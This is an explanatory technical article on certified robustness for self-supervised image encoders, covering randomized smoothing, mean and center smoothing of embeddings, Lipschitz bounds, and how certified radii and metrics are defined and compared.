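# Certified robustness of self-supervised image encoders

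## What does it mean to certify a model against small changes to an image?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, often of about a thousand numbers, which other programs can use in place of the pixels. This vector is called the image's embedding (or its "representation" or "feature vector"). A self-supervised encoder learns this mapping from images without human labels. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that proves limits on how much a small change to a network's input can change its output.

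Most work on certification concerns classifiers, networks that give each image one label from a fixed list. A label certificate is a proof that the label stays the same under every change to the image up to a given size. An encoder has no label to preserve, so the corresponding proof, a representation certificate, bounds how far those changes can move the embedding. Researchers often call both "certified robustness". Methods for certifying classifiers came first, and methods for encoders reuse most of their techniques.

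### Encoders and how they learn without labels

Developers train an encoder once, at some expense, and reuse it for many tasks. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, describe the two usual ways of building a classifier on top. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its embeddings, while fine-tuning adjusts the encoder as well. On STL10, a ten-class image set with only 5,000 labelled training images, their linear probe on a pretrained encoder classified 98.5% of test images correctly, compared with 75.5% for a deep network trained from scratch. On CIFAR10, which has 50,000 labelled training images, the figures were 95.4% and 95.3%, so pretrained encoders help most when labels are scarce. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, study encoders that companies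 offer as a cloud service. Clients build their classifiers on a network they cannot inspect, and any fragility in that encoder affects all of them.

Work on certified encoders often uses one of three families of training. In contrastive training, the program makes two copies of an image, randomly cropping, recolouring or flipping each one. It then adjusts the encoder until the two copies have similar embeddings and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. MoCo, the example Qu and colleagues work through, compares each image against a queue of embeddings from earlier images, which it computes with a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder. SimCLR has no queue and compares each image with the others in the same training batch.

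The masked autoencoder (MAE) uses masked reconstruction instead. It hides most of an image's patches and trains the encoder and a second network, the decoder, to fill in the missing pixels. Developers then discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

The third family matches images with text. Its best-known member is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public internet. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each image's vector is similar to the vector of its own caption but not to those of other images' captions. Captions are a looser form of supervision than labels, but they are still supervision, so CLIP is self-supervised only in a broad sense of the term.

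Contrastive training rewards a kind of stability because it pulls together the embeddings of randomly altered copies of the same image. But random alterations are a much weaker test than alterations chosen to make the encoder fail.

### Small changes and their size

In 2013 two research groups independently found that image classifiers fail under tiny, deliberately chosen changes to their input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example for a model f, which is an altered image x′ that lies within a small distance ε of the original x but for which f(x′) differs from f(x). In the paper's illustration, adding faint noise to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon, though a person sees no difference. An attack can also target an embedding instead of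 a label. One such attack described in the paper, published by Sabour and colleagues in 2016, searches for a barely altered image whose values at some hidden layer resemble those of a quite different picture.

"Small distance" needs a ruler. Write the image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the list of changes. Two measures dominate:

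- The ℓ2 size of δ is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ size (read "l-infinity") is the largest single change anywhere in the list.

An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel, but each only slightly. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across many pixels or concentrate in a few.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and the square root of that is about 388. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly therefore changes each number by 0.5/388, or about 0.0013, which is about a third of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Concentrated on a single number, the same budget changes it by half its range. On a CIFAR10 image, which has only 3,072 numbers, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly changes each number by about 2.3 grey levels. A radius reported on one dataset therefore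 can't be compared directly with a radius reported on another.

These measures also match human perception poorly. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel typically changes it by far more than 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, though hardly anyone would notice. The stickers that fool a classifier on a stop sign also exceed that limit by a wide margin. A certificate applies only to the set of changes it was computed for, so one limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 covers neither example.

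### Surviving attacks and having a proof

One way to assess a model's robustness is to attack it and count how often the attacks fail. Adversarial training, the most successful defence assessed this way, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failed attack shows only that one particular attack found nothing, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate covers every change within the stated size, including those that no existing attack would find.

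In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that being robust is different from having a proof of robustness. A heavily trained network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a one-line formula gives the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary, but if that distance is tiny, so is the certified radius. They also caution that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier can have a large certified radius around an image it confidently misclassifies.

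The certified radius at an image is the largest size of change for which a given proof holds. It can never exceed the true distance to the nearest harmful change, and it may be much smaller. For common networks, deciding whether a harmful change exists within a given distance is NP-complete. Finding the exact distance is therefore impractical for large networks, so practical methods compute a lower bound.

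Two of the main ways to compute such an underestimate are deterministic. Bound propagation starts with the whole set of permitted inputs and computes, layer by layer, the limits within which every internal value must lie. The Lipschitz method uses a known upper bound on how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs to convert the winning label's lead over the other labels into a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

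### A label certificate from random noise

The remaining approach, randomized smoothing, treats the network as a black box and was the first to scale. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described it as the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, the standard thousand-class benchmark.

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify an image x, make many copies of it, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, run f on all of them, and return the label that wins most often. This majority vote defines a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier. Let p be a proven lower bound on the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and suppose p exceeds one half. Then g returns the same label for every altered image within ℓ2 distance

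R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it takes a probability and returns the number of standard deviations below which that share of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. (A slightly sharper version of the theorem also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. The form with one bound assumes the worst, that the runner-up takes everything left over.)

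This works because the noisy copies of x form a cloud that moves with x. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the old and new clouds overlap, so a label that wins most of the old cloud also wins most of the new one if the shift is small enough. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of the old cloud. In the worst case consistent with p, f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the label's share of the new cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the shift. In the example, the label keeps at least 75% of the vote after a shift of 0.3, and the guarantee ends at 0.64, where this lower bound reaches one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee is possible from p alone, because for any larger shift some base classifier has the same p but a different winning label on the new cloud.

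The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so the method applies to networks of any size. However, f must be able to classify noisy images. At σ = 0.5 on a 224 by 224 image, the noise in one copy has an ℓ2 length of about 194, some three hundred times the certified radius. A network trained only on clean photographs may fail on such copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The guarantee applies only to g, and the base network f is as fragile as before when used directly. The vote also requires labels, so smoothing an encoder means averaging its embeddings, or finding some other centre for them, which requires a different proof.

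Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the model gives 90% of those copies the winning label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. Certifying each ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and about 1.5σ with 100, even when every copy gets the same label.

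*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on large Lipschitz-bounded networks, criticizes smoothing because it takes so much computation that most evaluations use 1,000 test images or fewer, and because even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high where security is critical. The amount of computation seems to me the more serious problem, because the user can choose the error rate, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy barely changed as they varied it. For ℓ2 changes, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists both smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leaders.

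### Scoring a certified classifier

A certified radius describes one image, so researchers score a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which its certified radius is at least r. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. The figures below are for the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues and come from a table in *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020).

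| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 | at 3.0 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.470 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0.720 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 0.863 |

Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy on clean images. Certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero beyond the largest radius that the number of noise samples can certify, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

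The last column summarizes each row with its average certified radius. Zhai and colleagues define this as the mean radius over the whole test set, counting every misclassified image as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. A single number is convenient but can mislead. In the table, the classifier with the highest average certified radius gets the fewest unaltered images right.

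*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average can rank a useless classifier above a useful one. Because Φ⁻¹ climbs steeply near 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. The paper compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1, one that ignores the image and always gives the same answer, and one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 200 noisy copies per image, the first has the higher average certified radius, 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for any larger number of copies. The paper also found that training methods which had raised the average on CIFAR10 did worse than plain noise training on hard images. Where a paper gives both, I'd trust the full curve of certified accuracy over the average.

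Papers differ on which images to include when averaging the certified radius. Liu and colleagues leave out misclassified images. On STL10, they report an average of 1.482 for a smoothed classifier that was built by fine-tuning CLIP's encoder and gets 61.2% of images right. Zhai and colleagues count misclassified images as zero, which would lower that average to about 0.91.

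## What can be guaranteed about an embedding when there is no label?

An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the label, but almost any change to an image shifts its embedding slightly. A guarantee for an embedding therefore has to state how much movement is acceptable and how to measure it. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) observe in *Center Smoothing* that it isn't obvious what robustness should aim for when a network's output is not a class.

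### Why certify the encoder at all?

A company that controls its whole classifier could certify the labels and ignore the embeddings. The developer of a public encoder can't do this, because it doesn't know which classifiers other people will build. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) describes an impersonation attack that doesn't require this knowledge either, because it uses only the encoder. The attacker picks an image to disguise and a target image, then adjusts the pixels of the first step by step so that its embedding approaches the target's. A small ℓ∞ limit on the changes keeps the image looking much the same to a person. A classifier built on the encoder receives only the embedding, so it has little information to distinguish the two images once their embeddings nearly coincide.

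Petrov and Kwiatkowska tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, using MoCo v2 as the public encoder and a linear probe as the private classifier. The share of disguised images that fooled the probe was 34% after 3 steps of adjustment, 63% after 10 and 76% after 50. They then fine-tuned MoCo v2 in three ways to resist attacks on its embeddings. The success rate fell to between 15% and 19% at 3 steps but was still between 72% and 76% at 50 steps, though by then the altered images had distortions that a person could spot. Defences that weaken a short attack may barely affect a longer one, which is a good reason to want a proof.

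Untargeted changes to an image can also move its embedding a long way. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) ran six tests on four self-supervised chest X-ray encoders, including realistic image corruptions and attacks without access to the encoder's internals. In the worst case, the similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered images fell to 0.33. None of the encoders was robust by default.

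One can instead estimate an encoder's robustness by attacking a classifier built on it and reporting how often the classifier is still correct. *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning* (Wang and Liu, 2022) objects that the result depends on the attack, requires labels the encoder never used, and can't show whether the robustness comes from the encoder or the layer on top. A label certificate for one particular classifier removes only the dependence on the attack.

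### Three forms of the guarantee

Write h(x) for the embedding of image x, and d for a measure of distance between embeddings. A representation certificate at x consists of a size ε and a bound B such that

d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ B for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Kumar and Goldstein use this form with ℓ2 changes to the input and almost any measure of distance between outputs. Unlike a label certificate, this one has two numbers for each image. Fixing ε gives a limit on how far the embedding can move, and fixing B gives a certified radius.

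Some guarantees hold for every image at once. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) take an encoder whose embeddings all have length one and average its output over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the image. They prove that the averaged encoder has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.5, an ℓ2 change of 0.25 to any image moves its embedding by at most 0.40. At the same σ, the bound reaches 2 at a change of about 1.25 and guarantees nothing for larger changes, since two averages of unit-length vectors can't be more than 2 apart.

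Other proofs bound the angle between the embeddings instead of the distance. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A third kind of proof compares the altered image with another image z.

| Form | What holds for every x′ within ε of x | What an attacker cannot do | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
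| Distance bound | h(x′) lies within distance B of h(x) | Move the embedding out of a ball of radius B | Reach another image's embedding inside the ball |
| Cosine bound | The cosine similarity of h(x′) and h(x) is at least c | Turn the embedding through more than a fixed angle | Change its length, or turn it by less |
| Instance-level bound | h(x′) is more similar to h(x) than to h(z) | Make x pass for z | Move the embedding far from both, or imitate an image other than z |

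For embeddings of length one, a distance bound and a cosine bound are equivalent, because the squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for its certified radius at a cosine of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a distance of 1.

Cosine bounds are harder to combine. With ordinary distances, a movement of 1 followed by another of 1 takes the embedding at most 2 from its starting point. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, doesn't follow this rule. Turning an embedding by 30 degrees puts it at a cosine distance of 0.134 from its starting point, but turning it another 30 degrees in the same direction puts it at 0.5, nearly four times as far. Kumar and Goldstein show that the total cosine distance is at most twice the sum of the two steps, which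 is enough for their proof to work but at least doubles the bound it gives.

The instance-level form comes from Wang and Liu, who apply it to contrastive encoders under ℓ∞ changes. Their condition requires the altered embedding to stay on x's side of the plane midway between the directions of h(x) and h(z). In effect, this is a label certificate with two made-up classes, "x" and "z", so existing tools for verifying classifiers can compute it. The radius depends on z, so they average it over many pairs of images. *RVCL* (Wang and Liu, 2023) later added a probabilistic version of the definition.

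The same problem arises for graphs, such as social networks. In *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023) wanted to certify encoders against an attacker who adds false connections, but found that the usual measures of robustness all relied on the labels of a particular task. They adapted Wang and Liu's definition into a stricter one, which requires the altered graph to be more similar to a second, randomly altered copy of the same original than to any other graph in the comparison set.

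A small enough distance bound implies the instance-level guarantee. If h(x) and h(z) have length one and are a distance D apart, any bound B below D/2 keeps the altered embedding closer to h(x) than to h(z). The converse is false, since an embedding can move far from h(x) without getting closer to h(z). In a face search, an instance-level certificate would stop an attacker from passing off one person's photograph as another's, but not from making the search miss the photograph.

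### What counts as a small movement?

Multiplying every embedding by ten makes every distance ten times larger, including B. A linear probe can cancel this by dividing its weights by ten, and it then makes the same predictions as before. The rescaled encoder is as useful and as fragile as the original, but its certificate looks ten times worse. Raw distance bounds for two encoders therefore can't be compared unless the scale is fixed. Pautov and colleagues fix it by requiring embeddings of length one, as does *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), which smooths the encoders of large pretrained models. Petrov and Kwiatkowska instead report the share of pairs of unaltered images whose embeddings are closer together than the distance in question.

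Cosine similarity ignores scale, but it changes when the same vector is added to every embedding. Two images with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 10) to every embedding moves these two to (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is about 0.995, although the distance between them hasn't changed and a linear probe could cancel the shift by adjusting its constant term. A guaranteed cosine of at least 0.9 would be a strong result for the original encoder, but after the shift it would allow an attacker to turn one image's embedding into the other's.

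An encoder can have a perfect distance certificate and still be useless. If it maps every image to the same point, no attack can move its embeddings, so the certificate holds at every radius. Training can produce such an encoder by accident when the only goal is to give two copies of an image the same embedding, because giving every image the same embedding also meets that goal. Contrastive methods avoid this by also pushing the embeddings of different images apart.

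*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) defines a feature as a function that gives each data point a single number. A feature counts as robust if, for all but a small share γ of points, no change of size up to ε moves that number by δ or more. The feature must also vary substantially across the dataset, and its total squared deviation from the mean is fixed at one. This sets the feature's scale and excludes constant functions, which would otherwise count as robust.

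For some data, a feature can be both stable and varied. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the points form two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. They construct a feature that takes one value on the first cluster and another on the second, and it stays the same even if an attacker moves every point by ε. For less cleanly separated data, they prove a limit on how stable any feature with this much variation can be. No such limit would hold without the variation requirement, because a constant function is perfectly stable.

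A feature that varies between images isn't necessarily useful. The average brightness of a photograph differs from image to image and is extremely stable, because a small ℓ2 change barely moves an average over so many pixels, but it would hardly help tell a cat from a dog. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that their features carry information about labels, though in their experiments the features did. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) defines a robust feature as one that is predictive as well as stable, but checking whether a feature is predictive requires labels.

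The instance-level form gives some protection here, because an encoder that maps all images to one point fails it. Such an encoder makes the altered image exactly as similar to z as to x, and the definition requires it to be more similar to x. But an encoder can distinguish individual images without capturing anything a later task needs. Stability measures don't reveal this, so they should be reported with a measure of usefulness, usually the accuracy of a linear probe. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's experiments, the fine-tuning that made MoCo v2 harder to attack also reduced its linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet from 67% to between 57% and 60%.

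Even with a sensible scale and a useful encoder, there is no natural threshold for B. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that embeddings are packed more densely in some regions than in others, so a movement that is harmless for one image may carry another past several neighbours. Suppose the embeddings of two images are 80 degrees apart. A guaranteed cosine of 0.5 allows an altered image's embedding to turn up to 60 degrees from the original, which could leave it much closer to the other image. To stay closer to the original, it must turn less than 40 degrees, which requires a cosine above 0.77. If the two images were 150 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5 would be enough.

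The cosine that a decision needs depends as much on the task as on the image. Xia and colleagues calculated it for each decision in two tasks, classifying ImageNet photographs and matching COCO photographs to their captions. Caption matching needed much higher values. Many captions describe similar scenes, so the best wrong caption often has an embedding close to that of the right one, whereas a classifier trained on 50 ImageNet classes can keep its classes well apart. A single threshold such as 0.5 lets researchers compare encoders, but it has no special meaning for any task.

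Certificates also differ in the embedding from which they measure movement. Kumar and Goldstein, like Pautov and colleagues, compare the smoothed encoder's outputs for the original and altered images. Xia and colleagues compare the smoothed embedding of the altered image with the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image. Only the second comparison includes the movement caused by smoothing itself, which lowers the guarantee even without an attack. If the embeddings of an image's noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.8 with its clean embedding, Xia and colleagues' guarantee is 0.8 at ε = 0 and falls as ε grows.

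Which of these is more useful depends on what the client has stored. A photo library that indexed millions of images with the original encoder, and later switched to the smoothed one for new queries, needs the comparison with the original. A client who recomputes everything with the smoothed encoder needs only the other. For ordinary distances, the first kind of certificate can be converted into the second by adding the gap between the smoothed and original embeddings of the unaltered image. Kumar and Goldstein call this gap the "smoothing error". In their experiments, on tasks including face detection and image generation, it stayed well below the certified bound. As with smoothed classifiers, neither kind of certificate covers the original network when a client uses it directly.

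### Stable embeddings and stable labels

A guarantee that an attacker can move an embedding only slightly does not guarantee that its label will stay the same, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a client's classifier answers "cat" when the first coordinate of the embedding is positive and "dog" otherwise. Image P has the embedding (0.1, 3), and an attacker can move it by up to 0.2 in any direction. This is enough to reach (−0.1, 3), which changes the label from "cat" to "dog". Image Q has the embedding (3, 0), and an attacker can move it by up to 2, ten times as far, but its label stays "cat" because its first coordinate never falls below 1.

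Whether an image keeps its label depends on how far its embedding moves relative to the margin, the distance from the embedding to the point where the decision changes. P loses its label even though it meets a much stricter limit on its embedding than Q does. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call robustness of the embedding a stronger requirement than robustness of the classification, because it restrains an intermediate step as well as the final output, but this does not hold in general.

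Xia and colleagues smoothed a CLIP encoder with added denoising components and tested it on ImageNet photographs against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. They could guarantee a cosine similarity above 0.5 for only 37% of the images, but could certify a correct label for 73%. Much of the movement that the embedding certificate had to allow for would not have changed the predicted class.

It could still matter to a second client who uses the same encoder to sort photographs into "outdoors", when the second coordinate is above 1, and "indoors" otherwise. P's second coordinate can't fall below 2.8, so P is safe for this client. But Q can move from (3, 0) to (3, 1.5), which changes its label from "indoors" to "outdoors". The first client's label certificate for Q would still be true, but it wouldn't help the second client. The distance bound of 2 is useful to both because each can compare it with its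 own margin for Q, which is 3 for the first client and 1 for the second.

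## How does adding random noise produce a guarantee about an embedding?

Smoothing an encoder, like smoothing a classifier, starts with many noisy copies of the image. In both cases, the guarantee depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image. A smoothed classifier takes a vote across the copies. For an encoder, Pautov and colleagues instead take the mean of the copies' embeddings, while Kumar and Goldstein take the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the embeddings, a method they call center smoothing.

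### Taking the mean

Let f be an encoder whose embeddings all have length one, and let g(x) be the mean of f(x + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Pautov and colleagues derive a Lipschitz constant for g of √(2/π)/σ, or about 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

Their proof asks how fast g changes as the image moves in some direction v of length one. Moving the image changes only the weight that each noisy copy carries in the mean, and for Gaussian weights calculus gives

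rate of change = (1/σ²) · mean of [(η·v) f(x + η)],

where η·v is the part of the noise that points along v. Since f always has length one, the length of this mean is at most the average size of η·v, divided by σ². The noise along any single direction follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, and its average size is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² leaves √(2/π)/σ, and because this holds for every direction and every image, it is a Lipschitz constant for g.

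The constant doesn't depend on the number of pixels because only one direction of the noise matters. Pautov and colleagues note that a more obvious version of the argument uses the length of the whole noise vector, which grows with image size. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and σ = 0.5, that version would give a constant of about 776 instead of 1.6, which would make the certificate worthless.

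No constant smaller than √(2/π)/σ holds for all encoders. Suppose an encoder divides the space of images with a flat boundary and returns a vector u on one side and −u on the other. For an image on the boundary, half the noisy copies give u and half give −u, so their mean is zero. As the image crosses the boundary, the mean moves away from zero at a rate of exactly √(2/π)/σ. For larger changes, a curved bound is tighter. Kumar and Goldstein quote one from a 2019 paper by Adva Wolf, which for embeddings of length one is 4Φ(ε/2σ) − 2. The curved and straight-line bounds are nearly equal at ε = 0.5σ (0.39 and 0.40), but differ more at ε = 2σ (1.37 and 1.60).

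The mean itself usually has a length below one, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel. This matters to a client who compares embeddings by cosine similarity. A shift of 0.40 can turn a mean of length 0.9 by at most 26 degrees, but it can turn a mean of length 0.5 by 53 degrees. An image on whose noisy copies the encoder disagrees therefore gets a weaker guarantee about direction, even though its distance bound is the same as every other image's. (The Feature-Space Smoothing of Xia and colleagues bounds the cosine directly.)

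### Estimating the mean and using it

The theorem is about the exact mean, but a program can only estimate it. The average of n noisy embeddings of length one is typically within 1/√n of the exact mean, whatever the number of dimensions. That is about 0.03 when n is 1,000 and 0.003 when n is 100,000. A bound on the computed vectors has to allow for this error twice, once for the original image and once for the altered one.

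Pautov and colleagues deal with sampling error in a particular task, few-shot classification, in which a system must recognize new classes from a handful of labelled examples. Their classifier averages the embeddings of each class's examples into a "prototype" and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. Changing that answer means pushing the smoothed embedding across the plane midway between the two nearest prototypes, c₁ and c₂. Its distance from that plane is

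γ = (‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖),

and dividing γ by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius for the label. If the embedding is 0.5 from c₁ and 0.9 from c₂, and the prototypes are 0.8 apart, γ is 0.35, so at σ = 1 the certified radius is 0.44.

The paper squares the length in the denominator of this formula, both in its statement and in its pseudocode, but its derivation leads to the version above. Squaring the length would raise the radius in the example from 0.44 to 0.55, and it would overstate the radius whenever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of their certified radii are too large.

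Random error in an estimated mean makes its squared distance from a prototype too large on average. Pautov and colleagues avoid this by computing two means from separate batches of noise, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the dot product of the two differences. Because the errors in the two batches are independent, the expected value of the dot product is the true squared distance. They put a confidence interval around it with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value. The program adds noisy copies until the interval for the nearest prototype no longer overlaps the others, and abstains if it still does after 500,000 copies. With five classes and the default settings, the chance of a false certificate is at most about 0.6%.

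They tested the method on three image collections:

- CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, half of which they kept for testing.
- miniImageNet has 20 test classes, with 600 images of 84 by 84 pixels in each.
- CIFAR-FS also has 20 test classes, drawn from the small images of CIFAR-100.

Pautov and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 512-dimensional embeddings as the encoder and certified 500 images per collection, with one or five labelled examples per class. The classifier abstained on 1.2% to 3.4% of the images. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 noisy copies. On the bird photographs, certification took 0.04 seconds per image when the program added copies in batches of 1,000, and 4.7 seconds with batches of 100,000. They also attacked the smoothed classifiers. A 20-step attack did more damage than a single-step one, especially for large changes,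 but the classifiers remained robust.

The method takes little compute on the small network in these experiments, but the results are weak evidence about self-supervised encoders, because this network was trained on labelled few-shot tasks. *Provably Robust Adaptation* applies the same kind of smoothing to CLIP-type models and considers a different attacker, who alters the labelled examples instead of the image to be classified. If the attacker can move each altered example only a limited ℓ2 distance, the Lipschitz bound limits how far its embedding can move, and therefore how much the class's score can change. With a denoising model to clean up the noisy copies, the method certified 48% of test images on Tiered-ImageNet against an attacker who alters seven examples, while the earlier methods certified none. Part of this gain comes from assuming a weaker attacker, because the earlier methods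 allow arbitrary changes to the altered examples.

### Taking a centre instead

A mean requires vectors of limited length, since a single very large embedding could move the mean anywhere. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing avoids this requirement by defining the smoothed output as the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Moving an output that is already outside the ball further away doesn't change the centre. The method needs only a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the outputs can be images, sets or bounding boxes as well as embeddings. Other researchers have built fairness certificates on center smoothing.

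Let c be the smoothed output for an image x, and suppose that a ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the noisy outputs of every permitted altered image x′. The smoothed output for x′, c′, is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of those same outputs, so that ball's radius is at most R. Because one ball contains more than half of the outputs and the other contains at least half, they must share a point. That point is within R of both c and c′, so altering the image moves the smoothed output by at most 2R.

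The formula behind label certificates lets us find R without testing every altered image, because we can treat "the output lands inside the ball" as a label. If a share p of the noisy copies of x have this label, so do at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) of the noisy copies of any image within ε of x. This bound is above one half when p exceeds Φ(ε/σ). For ε = 0.5σ, R therefore only has to be large enough for the ball to contain about 69% of the noisy outputs of the original image. The required share rises to 84% for ε = σ and 98% for ε = 2σ.

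A program works with samples, and Kumar and Goldstein's usual settings lead to the following procedure:

1. Compute the outputs for 10,000 noisy copies of x, and choose as the centre the output with the smallest median distance to all the others.
2. Compute 10,000 fresh outputs to check that the ball around this centre really does contain about half of them, and abstain if it doesn't.
3. Compute another million outputs and measure the distance of each from the centre.
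4. Find the distance R̂ that covers a share q of them, and report 3R̂ as the bound.

The share q is slightly larger than Φ(ε/σ):

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ) + √(ln(1/α₂)/2m).

Here Δ, usually 0.05, allows for error in finding the ball, m is the number of outputs in step 3, and α₂ is the accepted chance that the measured distances are unrepresentative. For ε = 0.5σ, Δ raises the requirement from 0.69 to 0.734, and the last term raises it further to 0.736.

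The bound is 3R̂ rather than 2R̂ because finding the smallest ball exactly can be computationally intractable. If the smallest ball has radius r, any two points in it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any output inside it covers the whole smallest ball. Step 1 finds a centre at least that good, so the second ball adds 2R̂ to the bound instead of R̂. For Euclidean distances, better algorithms get close to the smallest ball, and using one would reduce the bound to little more than 2R̂.

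Kumar and Goldstein allow a 0.5% chance of error in choosing the centre and another 0.5% in measuring R̂, so the certificate holds with 99% probability. In their proof, the first error concerns the centre that the program computes for the altered image. The 0.5% chance therefore applies separately to each image an attacker submits, and an attacker who tries thousands of images might exceed the bound by luck.

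The share q can't exceed one, which limits the size of change the method can handle. With a million copies and Δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2.8σ. In the paper's face-detection experiment, with ε = 2σ and 10,000 copies, q is 0.9995, so only five of the 10,000 measured distances could exceed R̂. Even so, the certificate guaranteed that the box around a face would overlap its original position by at least 80% for image changes of up to 0.5.

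For cosine distance, the factor of two in its triangle inequality raises the bound from 3R̂ to 10R̂. This loosens the guarantee on the angle only slightly. For small angles, cosine distance is proportional to the square of the angle, so multiplying the distance by ten multiplies the angle by about 3.2. If the required share of an image's noisy embeddings lies within 10 degrees of the centre, certifying the cosine distance guarantees that the embedding turns by at most 32 degrees. Certifying the angle directly, which Kumar and Goldstein also do, guarantees at most 30 degrees.

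### Which bound is tighter?

For embeddings of length one, averaging over the noise gives every image the same bound, whereas the bound from center smoothing is tighter for images around which the encoder is already stable.

| | Mean | Center smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What the output must be | Vectors of limited length | Anything with a suitable distance |
| Bound at ε = 0.5σ | 0.39 | 3 × the distance that covers 74% of noisy embeddings |
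| Bound at ε = 2σ | 1.37 | 3 × the distance that covers 98.5% of them |
| Noisy copies needed to find the bound | None | About a million per image |
| Chance that the bound is false | None for the exact mean | Up to 1% |

At ε = 0.5σ, center smoothing gives the stronger guarantee only if 74% of the noisy embeddings lie within 0.13 of the centre, an angle of about 7.5 degrees. This condition is hard to meet for an encoder that was not trained on noisy images. At ε = 2σ, 98.5% of the embeddings must lie within about 26 degrees of the centre.

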